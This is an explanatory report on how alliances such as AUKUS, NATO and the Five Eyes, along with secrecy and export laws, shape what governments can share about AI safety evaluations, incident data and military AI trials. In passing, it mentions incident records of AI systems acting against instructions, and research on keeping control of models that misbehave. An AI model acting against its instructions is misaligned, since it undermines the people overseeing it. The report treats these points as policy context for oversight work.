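# How military alliances shape the sharing of AI safety knowledge and evaluations

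## What allies might share, and the rules that decide whether they can

AI safety knowledge is what governments, companies and researchers learn about how advanced AI systems fail or do harm, and how to prevent it. Most of the concern is about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. American companies build the strongest of these, but people nearly everywhere use them, so when one government finds a dangerous flaw in a model, other governments would usually want to know about it too.

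Alliances affect whether states share that fact with each other. States that have promised to defend one another, or that pool their intelligence, already have secure channels, vetted staff and some trust in each other's discretion. They also have secrecy and export laws, which are most restrictive in defence and intelligence, where allies work together most closely. The same rules can allow the United States to share a test result with Britain and bar Britain from passing it on.

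### The British and American testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after their release. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and ministers promised in the UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, to make its work "available to the world". In February 2025 the science ministry announced a "reset" under the present name (DSIT, 2025). In a statement to the UK Parliament about the renamed institute, a minister promised to share research "with our allies", a narrower audience. The institute still gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, so the change in wording may not mean much.

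The AI Security Institute reports on its website that it has £66 million in annual funding, more than 100 technical staff, and access to leading models before customers get them. It also lists briefing allied governments among its tasks. In July 2026 the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) the institute's move to the department at the centre of British administration.

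The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST. It too began as an AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The centre is now called CAISSI, but most documents from 2025 and 2026 use the older abbreviation.

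CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The word "unclassified" implies that other agencies lead the secret testing, but CAISI does work with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on methods and assessments.

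### Evaluations, incident data and research

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A government that offers to share one could be offering any of four things, which carry quite different risks.

- The method is the recipe: which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has, how a grader scores the answers. This is usually the easiest part to publish. The exception is a method for getting past a model's safeguards, which works as well for a criminal as for a tester.
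- The test questions lose their value once they are out. If they end up in the text on which a developer trains its next model, that model may recall the answers instead of working them out, and the score no longer measures ability. Some questions about weapons are also dangerous to print.
- From the results a defender learns what to prepare for, and an attacker learns which model to use. Bad results can also hurt the developer's business, and the developer may have opened its model to the testers in confidence.
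- Access to the model itself lets another government run its own tests. It can mean an ordinary account, a version with the safeguards switched off, or a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer can close an account. It can't recall a copy of the weights.

Incident data are records of cases in which AI systems failed, were misused or acted against instructions, along with what investigators know about the causes. A new record often describes a vulnerability that nobody has fixed yet. It may also identify a victim or provide evidence for a lawsuit against the developer.

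The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguished incident reporting from sharing safety information at a workshop in May 2026, in slides that appear as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Reporting normally goes one way, from a company to a government authority within a fixed time after the event, while developers, researchers, governments and civil society share information with one another continuously. The Forum's own exchange covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), threats of unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum warned against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, presumably because companies would then share less. A report to a national authority reaches other countries only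 if that authority decides to pass it on.

Safety research covers ways to make models behave as their developers intend, and ways to keep control of them when they don't. Much of it is ordinary published science. *Classified National Security Information* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009), a US executive order signed by President Obama, bars officials from classifying basic research that has no clear relation to national security. Applied work is harder to place, because a study of why safeguards fail also shows how to break them.

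### NATO, AUKUS, the Five Eyes and the UK-EU partnership

NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is based on a 1949 mutual-defence treaty. Its 32 members, in Europe and North America, agree to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all.

AUKUS is a technology pact among Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with no promise of mutual defence. The Australian Department of Defence describes it as a "technology and capability-sharing partnership" with two pillars. Pillar I covers nuclear-powered submarines for Australia, and Pillar II covers advanced military technology, including autonomy and AI. Export exemptions among the three countries support Pillar II.

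The Five Eyes is an intelligence arrangement between the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement to share intercepted communications.

The UK-EU Security and Defence Partnership, adopted in May 2025, is a political agreement that contains no defence guarantee. *EU and UK conclude a Security and Defence Partnership* (2025), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes it as a "structured political framework" for dialogue and consultation.

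These memberships overlap unevenly. Britain takes part in all four and the United States in three. France belongs to NATO and takes part in the partnership with Britain through the EU, but it is not in AUKUS or the Five Eyes.

### How a classified report reaches an ally

Membership in an alliance does not entitle a state to any particular document. When a government classifies a document, it legally marks the information as secret, which limits who may see it and makes disclosure an offence. An ally can read a classified document only after a series of separate decisions.

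In an invented example, an agency of the US Department of Defense tests an unreleased frontier model and finds that it can break into the control systems of water plants. The agency's report includes a paragraph that draws on intelligence about foreign hackers who want to do the same.

The agency first decides the classification level. Under the 2009 order, as published by the Information Security Oversight Office, an authorised official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The report is Confidential if disclosure would cause "damage", Secret if it would cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it would cause "exceptionally grave damage". The subject must also fall into a listed category, such as "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of infrastructure relating to national security. If there is significant doubt, the official is supposed to choose the lower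 level or not classify the report at all. Here the official chooses Secret and sets a declassification date, by default ten years away.

The order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so a developer's private test results are not covered at first. But officials may classify a collection of harmless items if together they reveal something sensitive that no single item does. A ranked list of published jailbreaks, matched to the systems they defeat, might qualify.

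The next rule is need to know, which means that a clearance alone is not enough to open the report, even for an American. The reader must have an official finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need for this particular information. Many of the people at universities and AI companies who are best able to check the agency's work will lack at least one of these.

The agency needs a disclosure decision before it can send the report to Britain. The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) sets out the procedure. A designated official of the body that produced the information makes the decision. Sharing must bring "a clearly defined benefit to the United States", and the report must not be classified above the level that national policy allows the official to disclose. Permitted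 levels and subjects vary by country, and the policy document that sets them goes only to officials who need it. Until the official decides, American negotiators may not make or imply a commitment to share the report.

If the answer is yes, the report gets a release marking, which names the foreign governments that may receive it. In the format of the Defense Security Service's *A Quick Reference Guide to Two Dissemination Controls*, the top of the page would read "SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR", meaning secret and releasable to the United States and Britain. But the intelligence source for the paragraph about foreign hackers has marked it NOFORN, so no foreign national may see it without disclosure approval. One such paragraph makes the whole document NOFORN, so the agency has to produce a version without it. Where practical, Pentagon officials also remove references to material they can't release,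 so the British reader may never learn that a paragraph is missing.

To share classified information, allies need a security-of-information agreement, a treaty in which two parties promise to protect each other's classified information to agreed standards. According to US regulations, in the copy hosted by CustomsMobile, each government agrees to give the other's secrets substantially the same protection as the other government does, and to accept limits on their use, including on transfers to third parties. The agreements do not oblige anyone to share. Britain has one with the United States and one with the EU. The EU agreement dates from 2020, and the UK government's *Security and defence partnership between the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2025) makes exchanges of classified information under the partnership subject to it.

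Britain then vouches for the individuals who will read the report, and the two governments' designated representatives transfer it across the Atlantic. They use channels that both governments have approved, so the agency can't simply email it. *International Transfers*, from the Pentagon's security agency (DCSA), explains this procedure.

Suppose France now asks Britain for a copy. Britain has to refuse, even though France is a NATO ally, runs water plants with similar equipment, and can protect classified information. The marking names only Britain and the United States, and only the American disclosure process can add another country. Britain's agreement with the United States also restricts onward transfers. Both restrictions rest on originator control, the rule that whoever receives another country's classified information may not pass it on without that country's consent. A security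 agreement between Britain and France would not help, because Britain would still need American consent to release the report.

Britain can ask the United States to add France to the countries allowed to see the information. The American agency then has to make the disclosure decision again, which means showing a new benefit, applying the limits that cover France and obtaining new assurances about French readers. Britain cannot avoid this by sharing a summary, because the American order requires anyone who summarises classified information to carry its markings over to the new document, and Britain has promised substantially the same protection. Information also stays classified if someone discloses it without permission.

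Britain has one lawful way to help France without asking permission. If the developer gives AISI access to the model, British testers can look for the flaw themselves. The finding would then belong to Britain, which could share it, subject to any promises it had made to the developer. Access to a model is therefore more useful to an ally than a copy of someone else's report.

Joint testing can limit what both governments may share. According to DSCA, the Pentagon's security cooperation agency, the US government's definition of foreign government information includes information the United States itself produces under a joint arrangement requiring confidentiality. A British-American test on those terms could leave the United States unable to brief a third ally without Britain's agreement.

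The 1992 Department of Defense directive also limits what the Pentagon can disclose at a meeting with several foreign governments to the lowest level of classified information that all of them may receive. All else equal, 32 governments meeting together will receive less than three would. In an emergency, a US commander in actual or imminent hostilities may release material up to Top Secret to an allied force taking part in the operation, but no comparable exception covers the routine, months-long exchange of test results that safety work mostly needs.

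### Export control

Export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or on showing them to foreign nationals at home. DTSA, the Pentagon office that handles both export control and the release of secrets, treats them separately in its *Guidance to Department of Defense (DoD) Components on Export Controls*, with different instructions for each. Information is classified according to the damage its disclosure would do, while export controls depend on what the item is, where it is going and who will receive it.

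Export control can therefore apply to unclassified knowledge. The United States keeps one control list for arms and another mainly for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Suppose a contractor on the water-plant test wrote an unclassified program that automates the search for flaws in industrial equipment. If the program falls under one of the lists, the company may need a licence to send the code to London, or even to show it to a British engineer in California. Lawyers call the second case a "deemed export".

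Employees' nationality can still matter after controlled items have been lawfully delivered to their organisation. American arms rules contain a special exemption, in the eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, for passing such items to an organisation's own staff who are dual nationals or come from a third country. Dividing staff by nationality is awkward for an AI laboratory, where one team may include a dozen nationalities.

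Both American regimes generally don't restrict published information. A researcher who publishes an unclassified finding often avoids the licensing problem that would arise from sending it privately to one ally. This is some reason to publish findings that are safe to release, but it doesn't help with dangerous findings, which allies would most want to exchange privately.

Export law can also apply to a commercial AI product, as it did in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

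### Mythos, Fable and Project Glasswing

The two models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic, an American AI company, withheld Mythos from the public because of its exceptional ability to find software vulnerabilities, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. That ability can help defenders repair a program or attackers break into it. Anthropic released Fable, which the Fund describes as a less powerful related model with stronger built-in safeguards, to the public.

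Anthropic gives access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. Approved users are mostly technology and cybersecurity companies and organisations that look after core computer infrastructure. Access gives them a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. US government agencies have also had access.

Glasswing is a company programme, so a foreign government that wants access has to persuade Anthropic to add a user, and may then still need Washington to permit the export. When a secrecy law is the obstacle, the foreign ministry can ask Washington to change the release marking. These obstacles can look much the same to a government without access.

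### Four questions for every case

Because several of these barriers can be at work at once, each case of sharing, or of refusing to share, calls for the same four questions:

1. What changed hands: a method, test questions, results, access to a model, incident data or research?
2. Who could receive it?
3. Which rule or decision settled that?
4. What reached people outside the circle?

Whether allies can share AI safety knowledge and evaluations may depend on an alliance's formal text, an export rule, one government's decision or a company's choice, and these often conflict. Ministers can sign a declaration on AI cooperation in the same month that a licensing office holds up the software.

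The question about outsiders, which covers other states, independent researchers and the public, is the hardest to answer because secret exchanges leave little public trace. An empty public record therefore does little to show that allies shared nothing, though it is good evidence that outside researchers had nothing to check.

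## AUKUS Pillar II: joint trials of military AI inside a shared export zone

Since 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States have exchanged AI models and training data in military trials. Most of these models pick out vehicles in drone footage or submarines in sonar recordings. They are much narrower than frontier models, but a country that uses an ally's model still needs to know how it fails. In 2024 the three governments also rewrote their export rules so that they could share military technology with fewer licences.

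### Upavon and Project Convergence

The first trial took place in April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield on Salisbury Plain in southern England. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023), it involved more than 70 military and civilian staff and contractors. They used British and Australian drones and a mix of ground vehicles, including a Challenger 2 tank and an armoured vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc. Teams from the three countries jointly built and tested models for detecting and tracking targets, and flew them on drones from different countries.

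When the mission changed, the teams retrained the models to recognise new targets and shared the updates. They did some of this retraining while the drones were in the air, which the Australian Department of Defence (2023) called a world first. Neither government published how well the retrained models performed, which matters because a model that learns a new target can get worse at recognising the old ones.

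In late 2023, the partners tested robotic ground vehicles in South Australia. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024), the aim was to find out whether the vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected in a "contested environment", which usually means one where an enemy is jamming or otherwise interfering.

The next big trial was part of Project Convergence, a multinational exercise that the US Army hosted in early 2024. In one sequence, described in Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems*, a British RedKite drone located opposing forces using an add-on to a military mapping program, and a second drone took detailed pictures to confirm the find. In the operations centre, a uniformed "AI officer" reviewed the information, then triggered an Australian XT-8 drone to carry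 out a simulated strike. A joint AI team retrained models and loaded them onto the aircraft during the trial, according to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*.

Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, told Inside Unmanned Systems that each country used to train its own models on its own data for its own equipment, but that the partners could now combine any of the three countries' datasets, models and platforms. She called it "a huge milestone" to be able to collect data, train a model, test it and adapt to an unexpected threat in under ten hours, close to the fighting.

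The ten-hour figure doesn't show how good the retrained model was or how much of the time went on testing. If data collection and training take most of the ten hours, testers have very little time to find any problems the retraining caused.

The pooled data may matter more for safety than the speed does. Image-recognition models often do badly on terrain, weather and equipment that were missing from their training data. Sablon said in an Australian Department of Defence article (2024) that the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its systems "based solely on US operational data".

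### Talisman Sabre and the Army Warfighting Experiment

At Exercise Talisman Sabre in Australia in July 2025, an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft carried AI models that the three countries had developed together. The models analysed signals from sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. The crew stayed in charge, and Wing Commander Kate Conroy described AI as "a helper, not a decider" in the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025).

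The same article mentions an earlier test during a US Navy exercise in March 2025, where the partners ran new versions of the algorithms against each other. This is the clearest public example of comparative evaluation in Pillar II. The department says the models help crews find submarines faster than human operators could alone, but gives no times or false alarm counts.

Elsewhere in the exercise, the partners used autonomous air, land and sea vehicles to detect and delay a mock amphibious landing. Japan joined one activity, which used underwater sound to send instructions to a large undersea drone. The Australian Department of Defence doesn't list Japan as a partner in the work on shared models, so a non-member seems able to join a communications test without getting the AI.

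The three countries returned to Salisbury Plain for three weeks in March 2026 for the Army Warfighting Experiment. They spent two weeks preparing and then took turns flying missions, according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026). Each country's drones sent their findings to a national server, which passed them directly to the other two countries. The partners also shared training images and, before launching any swarm, agreed on rules for what it could do.

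The Australian Department of Defence (2026) adds that the swarms grew from two drones in earlier exercises to six. Operators improved the models by repeatedly identifying and confirming targets, and engineers could retrain a model in the field and pass it to a partner "through common standards". An Australian drone operator called the software "pretty simple". The experiment ended with assessed missions that tested the operators and the drones' technical limits, but the department published no scores.

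### What a partner learns by running another country's model

In the shared pipeline, one country's drone records images, and soldiers from any of the three countries label what is in them. Engineers train a model on the pooled images and test it, usually on images held back from training. Another country's drone then runs the model in flight, and its footage is used in the next round of training.

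The three countries need common labels, a common file format and a common way to connect a model to a drone. Ideally they would also agree on a pass mark, so that they don't have to repeat each other's tests. The public accounts mention common standards but don't specify whether these include a pass mark.

If Britain flies an Australian model on a drone over Salisbury Plain in the rain, British engineers can see which vehicles it misses and which bushes it mistakes for tanks when using their cameras in their weather. They couldn't learn this from an Australian test report. A drone that may lose contact with its base has to carry its model on board, so these swaps probably involve the trained weights. With the weights, the British can keep testing the model in a laboratory after the exercise ends.

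A few days of flying reveal much less about rare errors. If a model mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one once in a thousand sightings, there is about an 82% chance that 200 sightings will include no such mistake. Test flights also won't reliably uncover a flaw that only an unusual input triggers, and they reveal little about the training data. For that, a partner needs the developer's training records and test logs, and the public accounts don't specify whether partners receive them.

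In their announcements of these trials, the governments gave no accuracy figures, false-alarm rates or failure counts, and did not explain how testers decided that a retrained model was fit to fly. These results may well exist but be classified. David Nockels, who leads Australia's work on Pillar II, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* in mid-2026 that "much of the work we do is classified". Either way, outside researchers can't learn from how the models failed.

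Some of the missing numbers would also help show whether Pillar II works. In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), Bryce Barros of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues that the partners should judge it by demonstrated performance against agreed requirements and by how quickly equipment enters use. He thinks the number of demonstrations is a poor measure.

The AUKUS partners have held many joint trials. *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026) reports the most recent, a maritime trial off southern California in October 2026. A more promising step for evaluation is the "test and reference environment" that the three navies planned to develop during 2026, according to the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year’s successes* (2026). It would simulate real operations, so in principle the three countries could test different models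 in the same scenario and compare the results.

### The American exemption and its excluded list

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) normally require a licence for American arms exports. Section 126.7, in force since September 2024, removes that requirement for many transfers among the three AUKUS countries. The trials at Upavon and Project Convergence took place before then, so governments could already swap models without the exemption. It probably matters more to companies and universities, which have fewer other legal routes for such transfers.

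The current text, in the eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, sets these main conditions:

- The transfer must be to or within the territory of Australia, the United Kingdom or the United States.
- The sender and the recipient must each be an eligible American registered with the State Department, a national government body of one of the three countries, or an "Authorized User", meaning a British or Australian organisation that the governments have vetted.
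- The item must not be on the Excluded Technology List.
- The transfer must stay below certain value limits and must not involve making major military equipment abroad.

In December 2025, the State Department added a second exemption for some transfers that support the three countries' armed forces on deployment. Classified items can also qualify for the main exemption, but they still need a disclosure decision and a release marking.

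The excluded list, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*, covers missile technology, cluster munitions, parts specific to the F-22 fighter, several kinds of classified electronics and much undersea equipment. The UK government's *Open General Licence (AUKUS Nations)* (2025) described similar exclusions more fully, including acoustic arrays that detect and classify submarines in real time, and single underwater sensors that pick out man-made tones and locate their source.

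The sonar models on the P-8A do closely related work, so they may fall outside the licence-free zone. If they do, the governments must have shared them under some other authority, and the AUKUS exemption did little to enable one of the most advanced examples of AI sharing in AUKUS.

### The British licence and the Australian act

Britain's counterpart is a general licence that covers military and dual-use items. The October 2025 version was open only to members of the authorised user community, required separate written approval for sensitive and classified material, and did not allow exports of parts for products bound for other countries. The government replaced it on 8 April 2026. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/10* (2026) mentions only one change, which is that exporters may now supply the three countries' armed forces when they are deployed.

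Australia's counterpart is the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024, which the UK government (2024) described as an exemption "of equivalent scope" to the American one. The act also created criminal offences for passing controlled technology outside the zone without a permit. One of these offences can apply inside Australia, if someone supplies the technology to a foreign national whom the act's exceptions don't cover.

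### An Australian researcher with test results

Suppose a researcher at an Australian university tests a targeting model and finds that it mistakes ambulances for troop carriers in heavy rain. Engineers built the model with American technical data, so American arms rules apply to it, and her results count as controlled technical data. The results are unclassified and not on the excluded list, and her university is an Authorized User. The American rules would treat possible recipients roughly as follows.

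| Recipient | Can she share without a new American licence? |
|---|---|
| A scientist at a British or American government laboratory | Yes, if the scientist is in one of the three countries |
| An engineer at a registered American defence company | Yes, on the same condition |
| A British university that is not an Authorized User | Not under this exemption |
| A Canadian government laboratory | Not under this exemption, although Canada is a close ally |
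| An Australian colleague in her own laboratory who is also a Canadian citizen | Probably, under a separate exemption for an organisation's own staff |
| A French employee in her laboratory | Possibly, if the university and the employee meet that exemption's conditions |
| A visiting foreign student who is not on the staff | Not under either exemption |

She also has to follow Australian law. Even if the Americans have no objection, she needs a permit or an exception in the Australian act before she shows the results to the French employee or the visiting student. If engineers had built the model without any American technology or help, she could probably ignore the American rules, but the Australian ones would still apply.

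Far fewer people could receive the results if they were classified. Under the US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the exemption for sharing classified items with dual nationals requires Australian or British citizenship and a security clearance equivalent to the American Secret level or higher. The colleague with Canadian citizenship might qualify, but the French employee would not.

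The exemption might also not cover an American expert hired to check the results. One company asked the State Department about a case in which Australia's defence department hires an American firm to advise on classified military electronics, using only Australian information. The State Department replied that a classified service like this falls outside the exemption even if no American hardware or data is transferred, but added that using classified information does not by itself make a service classified. An outside evaluator would want legal advice on whether the exemption covers its work before starting.

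### Whether the zone speeds up sharing

Australian officials think it does. In the webinar, Nockels said that about 620 Australian entities had registered and given notice of nearly 2,500 intended exports, and that the zone had enabled more than $460 million (presumably in Australian dollars) of licence-free exports from Australia. These figures are decent evidence that companies use the exemption, but they don't show how much AI data or how many test results moved, since one notification might cover only spare parts.

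The exemption also leaves out government-to-government sales, which a State Department official testified in 2023 made up the "vast majority" of US-Australian defence trade. The department told the Congressional Research Service (2026) in January that it was not changing how it handles transfers through those sales.

The most common complaint is about the excluded list. Nockels himself said that it "remains a barrier", and Australia has been lobbying Congress to allow more missile-related items, because the missile controls also cover some drones. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, has also asked Congress to shorten the list.

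In reply to similar complaints, the State Department said it had checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain and found that the list would have blocked about 18% of them from using the exemption. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. It also promised to review the list every year for the first five years, and pointed out that two of the critics had given no examples of entries that were too broad.

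A wait of about two and a half weeks is tolerable for a planned research project but far too long for a team that wants to retrain a model in ten hours, unless the partners get approval for the whole programme in advance. The 18% figure also counts a request about a minor component the same as one about a sonar model, so it is a poor measure of how much important technology the list restricts.

Critics also complain that American officials mark too many documents NOFORN (no foreign nationals). The export exemption doesn't change how officials mark documents. An official who isn't sure whether an ally may see a test report has good reason to choose the stricter marking, because a leak is more likely to end a career than an overcautious marking is. But some reports do draw on secret sources, as in the invented example about water plants, and allies can still get an edited version. Outsiders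 can't easily tell how often officials overuse the marking within AUKUS, because it appears mainly on documents they can't read.

The rules may also discourage work with countries outside the zone. If a project contains American technical data, a British or Australian team needs American approval before it can share the controlled results with, for example, a Canadian or Japanese partner. Some teams will avoid such partners rather than seek approval, and others may keep American technology out of their projects. The Australian act has an exception for fundamental research, which should protect most open science, but applied work on how military models fail is less likely to qualify.

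Companies asked Washington to widen the export zone. One suggested including Canada, and another proposed a general licence for passing unclassified items to NATO and Five Eyes partners in support of AUKUS. The State Department rejected both proposals, saying that Congress had written the law for Britain and Australia. That is a fair legal answer, but it doesn't address whether a wider zone would be a good idea.

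### Undersea drones and frontier models

On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers announced the first "signature project" of Pillar II. It will develop payloads and supporting systems for undersea drones, with deliveries from 2027, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). The missions include surveillance, strike, hunting submarines and protecting seabed infrastructure. Each country will first develop different payloads, which all three can fit to their drones and buy from one another.

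The project may fall under the excluded list, which covers design knowledge for some undersea vessels and classified ways of making undersea drones harder to detect. One company had already warned that this part of the list would disrupt both pillars of AUKUS. The State Department kept this part to protect critical technologies.

None of the public accounts of the trials or the signature project mentions frontier-model safety. According to *Five years on*, a review of Pillar II by the trade publication Shephard, the next priorities are likely to be common payloads, combat systems and electronic warfare. Classified work on frontier models could exist, but there is no public evidence of it.

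Britain and the United States set up a defence AI partnership in September 2026 to work on "trusted and interoperable" capabilities and on protecting critical infrastructure. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) lists only British and American participants. If the partnership comes to cover frontier models, Australia will need a separate arrangement to take part.

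The export exemption would do little for frontier models because it applies to items on the American arms list, and commercial AI models are generally not on it. If Washington decided to treat a new kind of model as a weapon, it could use Category XXI, which covers items that no other category on the list describes. The AUKUS exemption excludes everything in that category unless the State Department specifically says otherwise, so even exports to Britain and Australia would initially need a licence.

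## NATO: common principles, a review board and a promised testing network

AUKUS began its work on AI with trials, while NATO began with principles. In October 2021 NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy. In its public summary, the allies and NATO itself commit to six Principles of Responsible Use, which apply to every type of military AI:

- Lawfulness: people develop and use AI in line with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply.
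- Responsibility and accountability: a human being is clearly responsible for what the system does.
- Explainability and traceability: the people concerned can understand the system well enough, and NATO or a national authority can check it.
- Reliability: the system has defined uses, and testers check it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governability: operators can notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
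- Bias mitigation: developers take steps to minimise unintended bias in the system and its data.

The strategy treats the principles as a baseline, partly because some allies already had their own.

### What reliability asks of a tester

The reliability principle has the most to do with evaluation. It requires "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing of safety, security and robustness within those uses.

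Suppose Spain builds a model that finds ships in satellite images of the Baltic. The testers first need a written use case, such as finding ships longer than 50 metres in daylight for an analyst who checks every detection. They test safety by working out what happens when the model misses a ship or mistakes an island for one. They test security by trying to fool it, perhaps with a ship whose deck is painted to look like water. They test robustness by trying it on images with thin cloud or sea ice and on images from a different camera. They repeat all this whenever engineers retrain the model. Using it in the Black Sea would be a new use case and would need new tests.

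The principle sets no pass mark and no minimum number of test images, although both matter to an ally that wants to rely on the result. If the model misses 3 of 100 test ships, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 8 or 9%. A Norwegian officer who knows only that the model passed can't tell whether it is good enough for Norway.

Certification can follow "NATO and/or national" procedures, so Spain may certify its own model under its own procedures. The principle doesn't require Spain to show Norway the test report, or Norway to accept the certificate.

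Methods are easier to share. In February 2025 the US Department of Defense (2025) published a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, which any ally can read. It recommends involving testers from the start of development, evaluating a model continuously as engineers refine it, and supplementing physical tests with formal methods (mathematically rigorous ways of checking a system).

The reliability principle fits a ship detector much better than a frontier model, which people use for thousands of purposes. Testing a frontier model includes finding out what it could do for an attacker, who won't keep to the approved use case.

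### The Data and AI Review Board

In October 2022 the defence ministers agreed to create a Data and AI Review Board to put the principles into practice. NATO (2022) announced that the Board's first task would be to develop a "user-friendly" certification standard for responsible AI. Each member country nominates one person to the Board, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society.

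In the Board's mandate, NATO describes the certification standard as a "process standard". Such a standard normally covers whether a team defined the use case, kept records, ran tests and dealt with the risks it found. It wouldn't usually set a limit on how many ships a model may miss, so two countries could both follow it and still disagree about whether the same model is safe to use.

The Board also produces toolkits for responsible AI, and the people who run NATO's AI projects periodically assess their own work against the principles. Self-assessment takes few resources and can catch honest oversights, but it is weak protection against a team that is behind schedule and wants to pass. NATO also told the Board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. That instruction is reasonable, but such a team could use it to object to any demanding test.

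The Board's mandate includes collecting information from its toolkits and NATO's own projects and sharing it with the allies, who can use it if they wish. The mandate doesn't require any country to submit test reports or records of failures. National nominees can exchange good practice at meetings, and they may well tell one another about failures, as far as their governments allow.

Most of these rules bind only the "NATO Enterprise", meaning the headquarters, commands and agencies that belong to the alliance as a whole. NATO's newer Alliance Digital Strategy, published in January 2026, makes a similar distinction, with one important exception for shared networks (NATO, 2026).

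| Instrument | NATO's own bodies | Member countries |
|---|---|---|
| Six principles (2021) | Committed to follow them | Also committed, though some have their own national principles |
| Self-assessments | Project leaders complete them periodically | No requirement |
| Certification standard | Must comply once the Board issues it | May adopt it |
| Toolkits | The Board makes them for these bodies | May use them |
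| Alliance Digital Strategy (2026) | Must strive to meet its objectives | "Strongly encouraged" to align with it, but must do so when they join the networks for NATO-led operations |

NATO's members own most of the alliance's forces and equipment, so most of the military AI it would use in a war probably falls in the voluntary column.

### The missing certification standard

The Board met on 7 February 2023 to start work on the standard. NATO (2023) said the standard would be ready by the end of that year and would help "industries and institutions across the Alliance" check their projects.

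There is no public sign that the Board finished the standard. In May 2024, five months after the deadline, a data and AI adviser at NATO headquarters gave a public presentation on the Board's work, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024). It listed standards, assessments and toolkits among the Board's tasks but didn't name a standard that the Board had issued. The NATO Library's list of the alliance's AI news includes the start of work on the standard but no notice of its completion. The much longer timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), a web page that the alliance updated on 30 November 2026, doesn't mention its completion either.

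The Board may have issued the standard internally or included it in other guidance, but NATO meant it partly for companies, which can't follow it unless they can read it. Secrecy is also a poor explanation for the delay, because a checklist of good working practices contains little that an enemy could use.

### The testing "landscape"

In July 2024 NATO's leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported at the time that the alliance had not released the full document and that the official summary gave few details. The priorities NATO (2024) listed in its notice about the strategy include putting the principles into practice and making the allies' AI systems work together.

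In the summary, NATO promised "key elements" of an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the defence term for checking that a system works as specified and suits its use. The landscape would draw on test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. Allies would have access to specialised laboratories and testing facilities, and NATO would recommend baseline best practices for testing and certification.

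The summary also describes NATO as a possible "platform between Allies" for exchanging information, and says NATO needs to better understand which testers, certification services and "public and private AI safety bodies" already exist. In 2024, then, the alliance was still working out who could do the testing, and it didn't promise a common database of results.

By late 2026 parts of the promised testing network existed. DIANA has 182 test centres in 28 allied countries, but NATO doesn't say how many can test AI. DIANA supports many kinds of technology, and a laboratory that tests radio equipment or new materials may have nobody who can evaluate a language model. DIANA reached 182 centres in March 2024, four months before the revised strategy, so the figure doesn't measure progress since then.

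In June 2025, six countries (Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden) signed a letter of intent to establish the newer NATO Innovation Ranges. Finland hosted the first event, a technology demonstration, in December 2025. In March 2026 the range in Latvia, which specialises in uncrewed systems, began its first TEVV campaign. This is the clearest sign that part of the promised network now does some testing. In its account of the campaign, NATO doesn't name the systems or tests, or give the results.

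At the Ankara summit in July 2026, the leaders announced a NATO marketplace for counter-drone equipment, which could do more to make allies rely on each other's testing. It is meant to offer systems that are "NATO-tested" and compatible with one another. A government that buys from it would be trusting a test that another country may have run. If the marketplace also showed buyers the test scores, allies would be exchanging evaluations, though only for one class of equipment.

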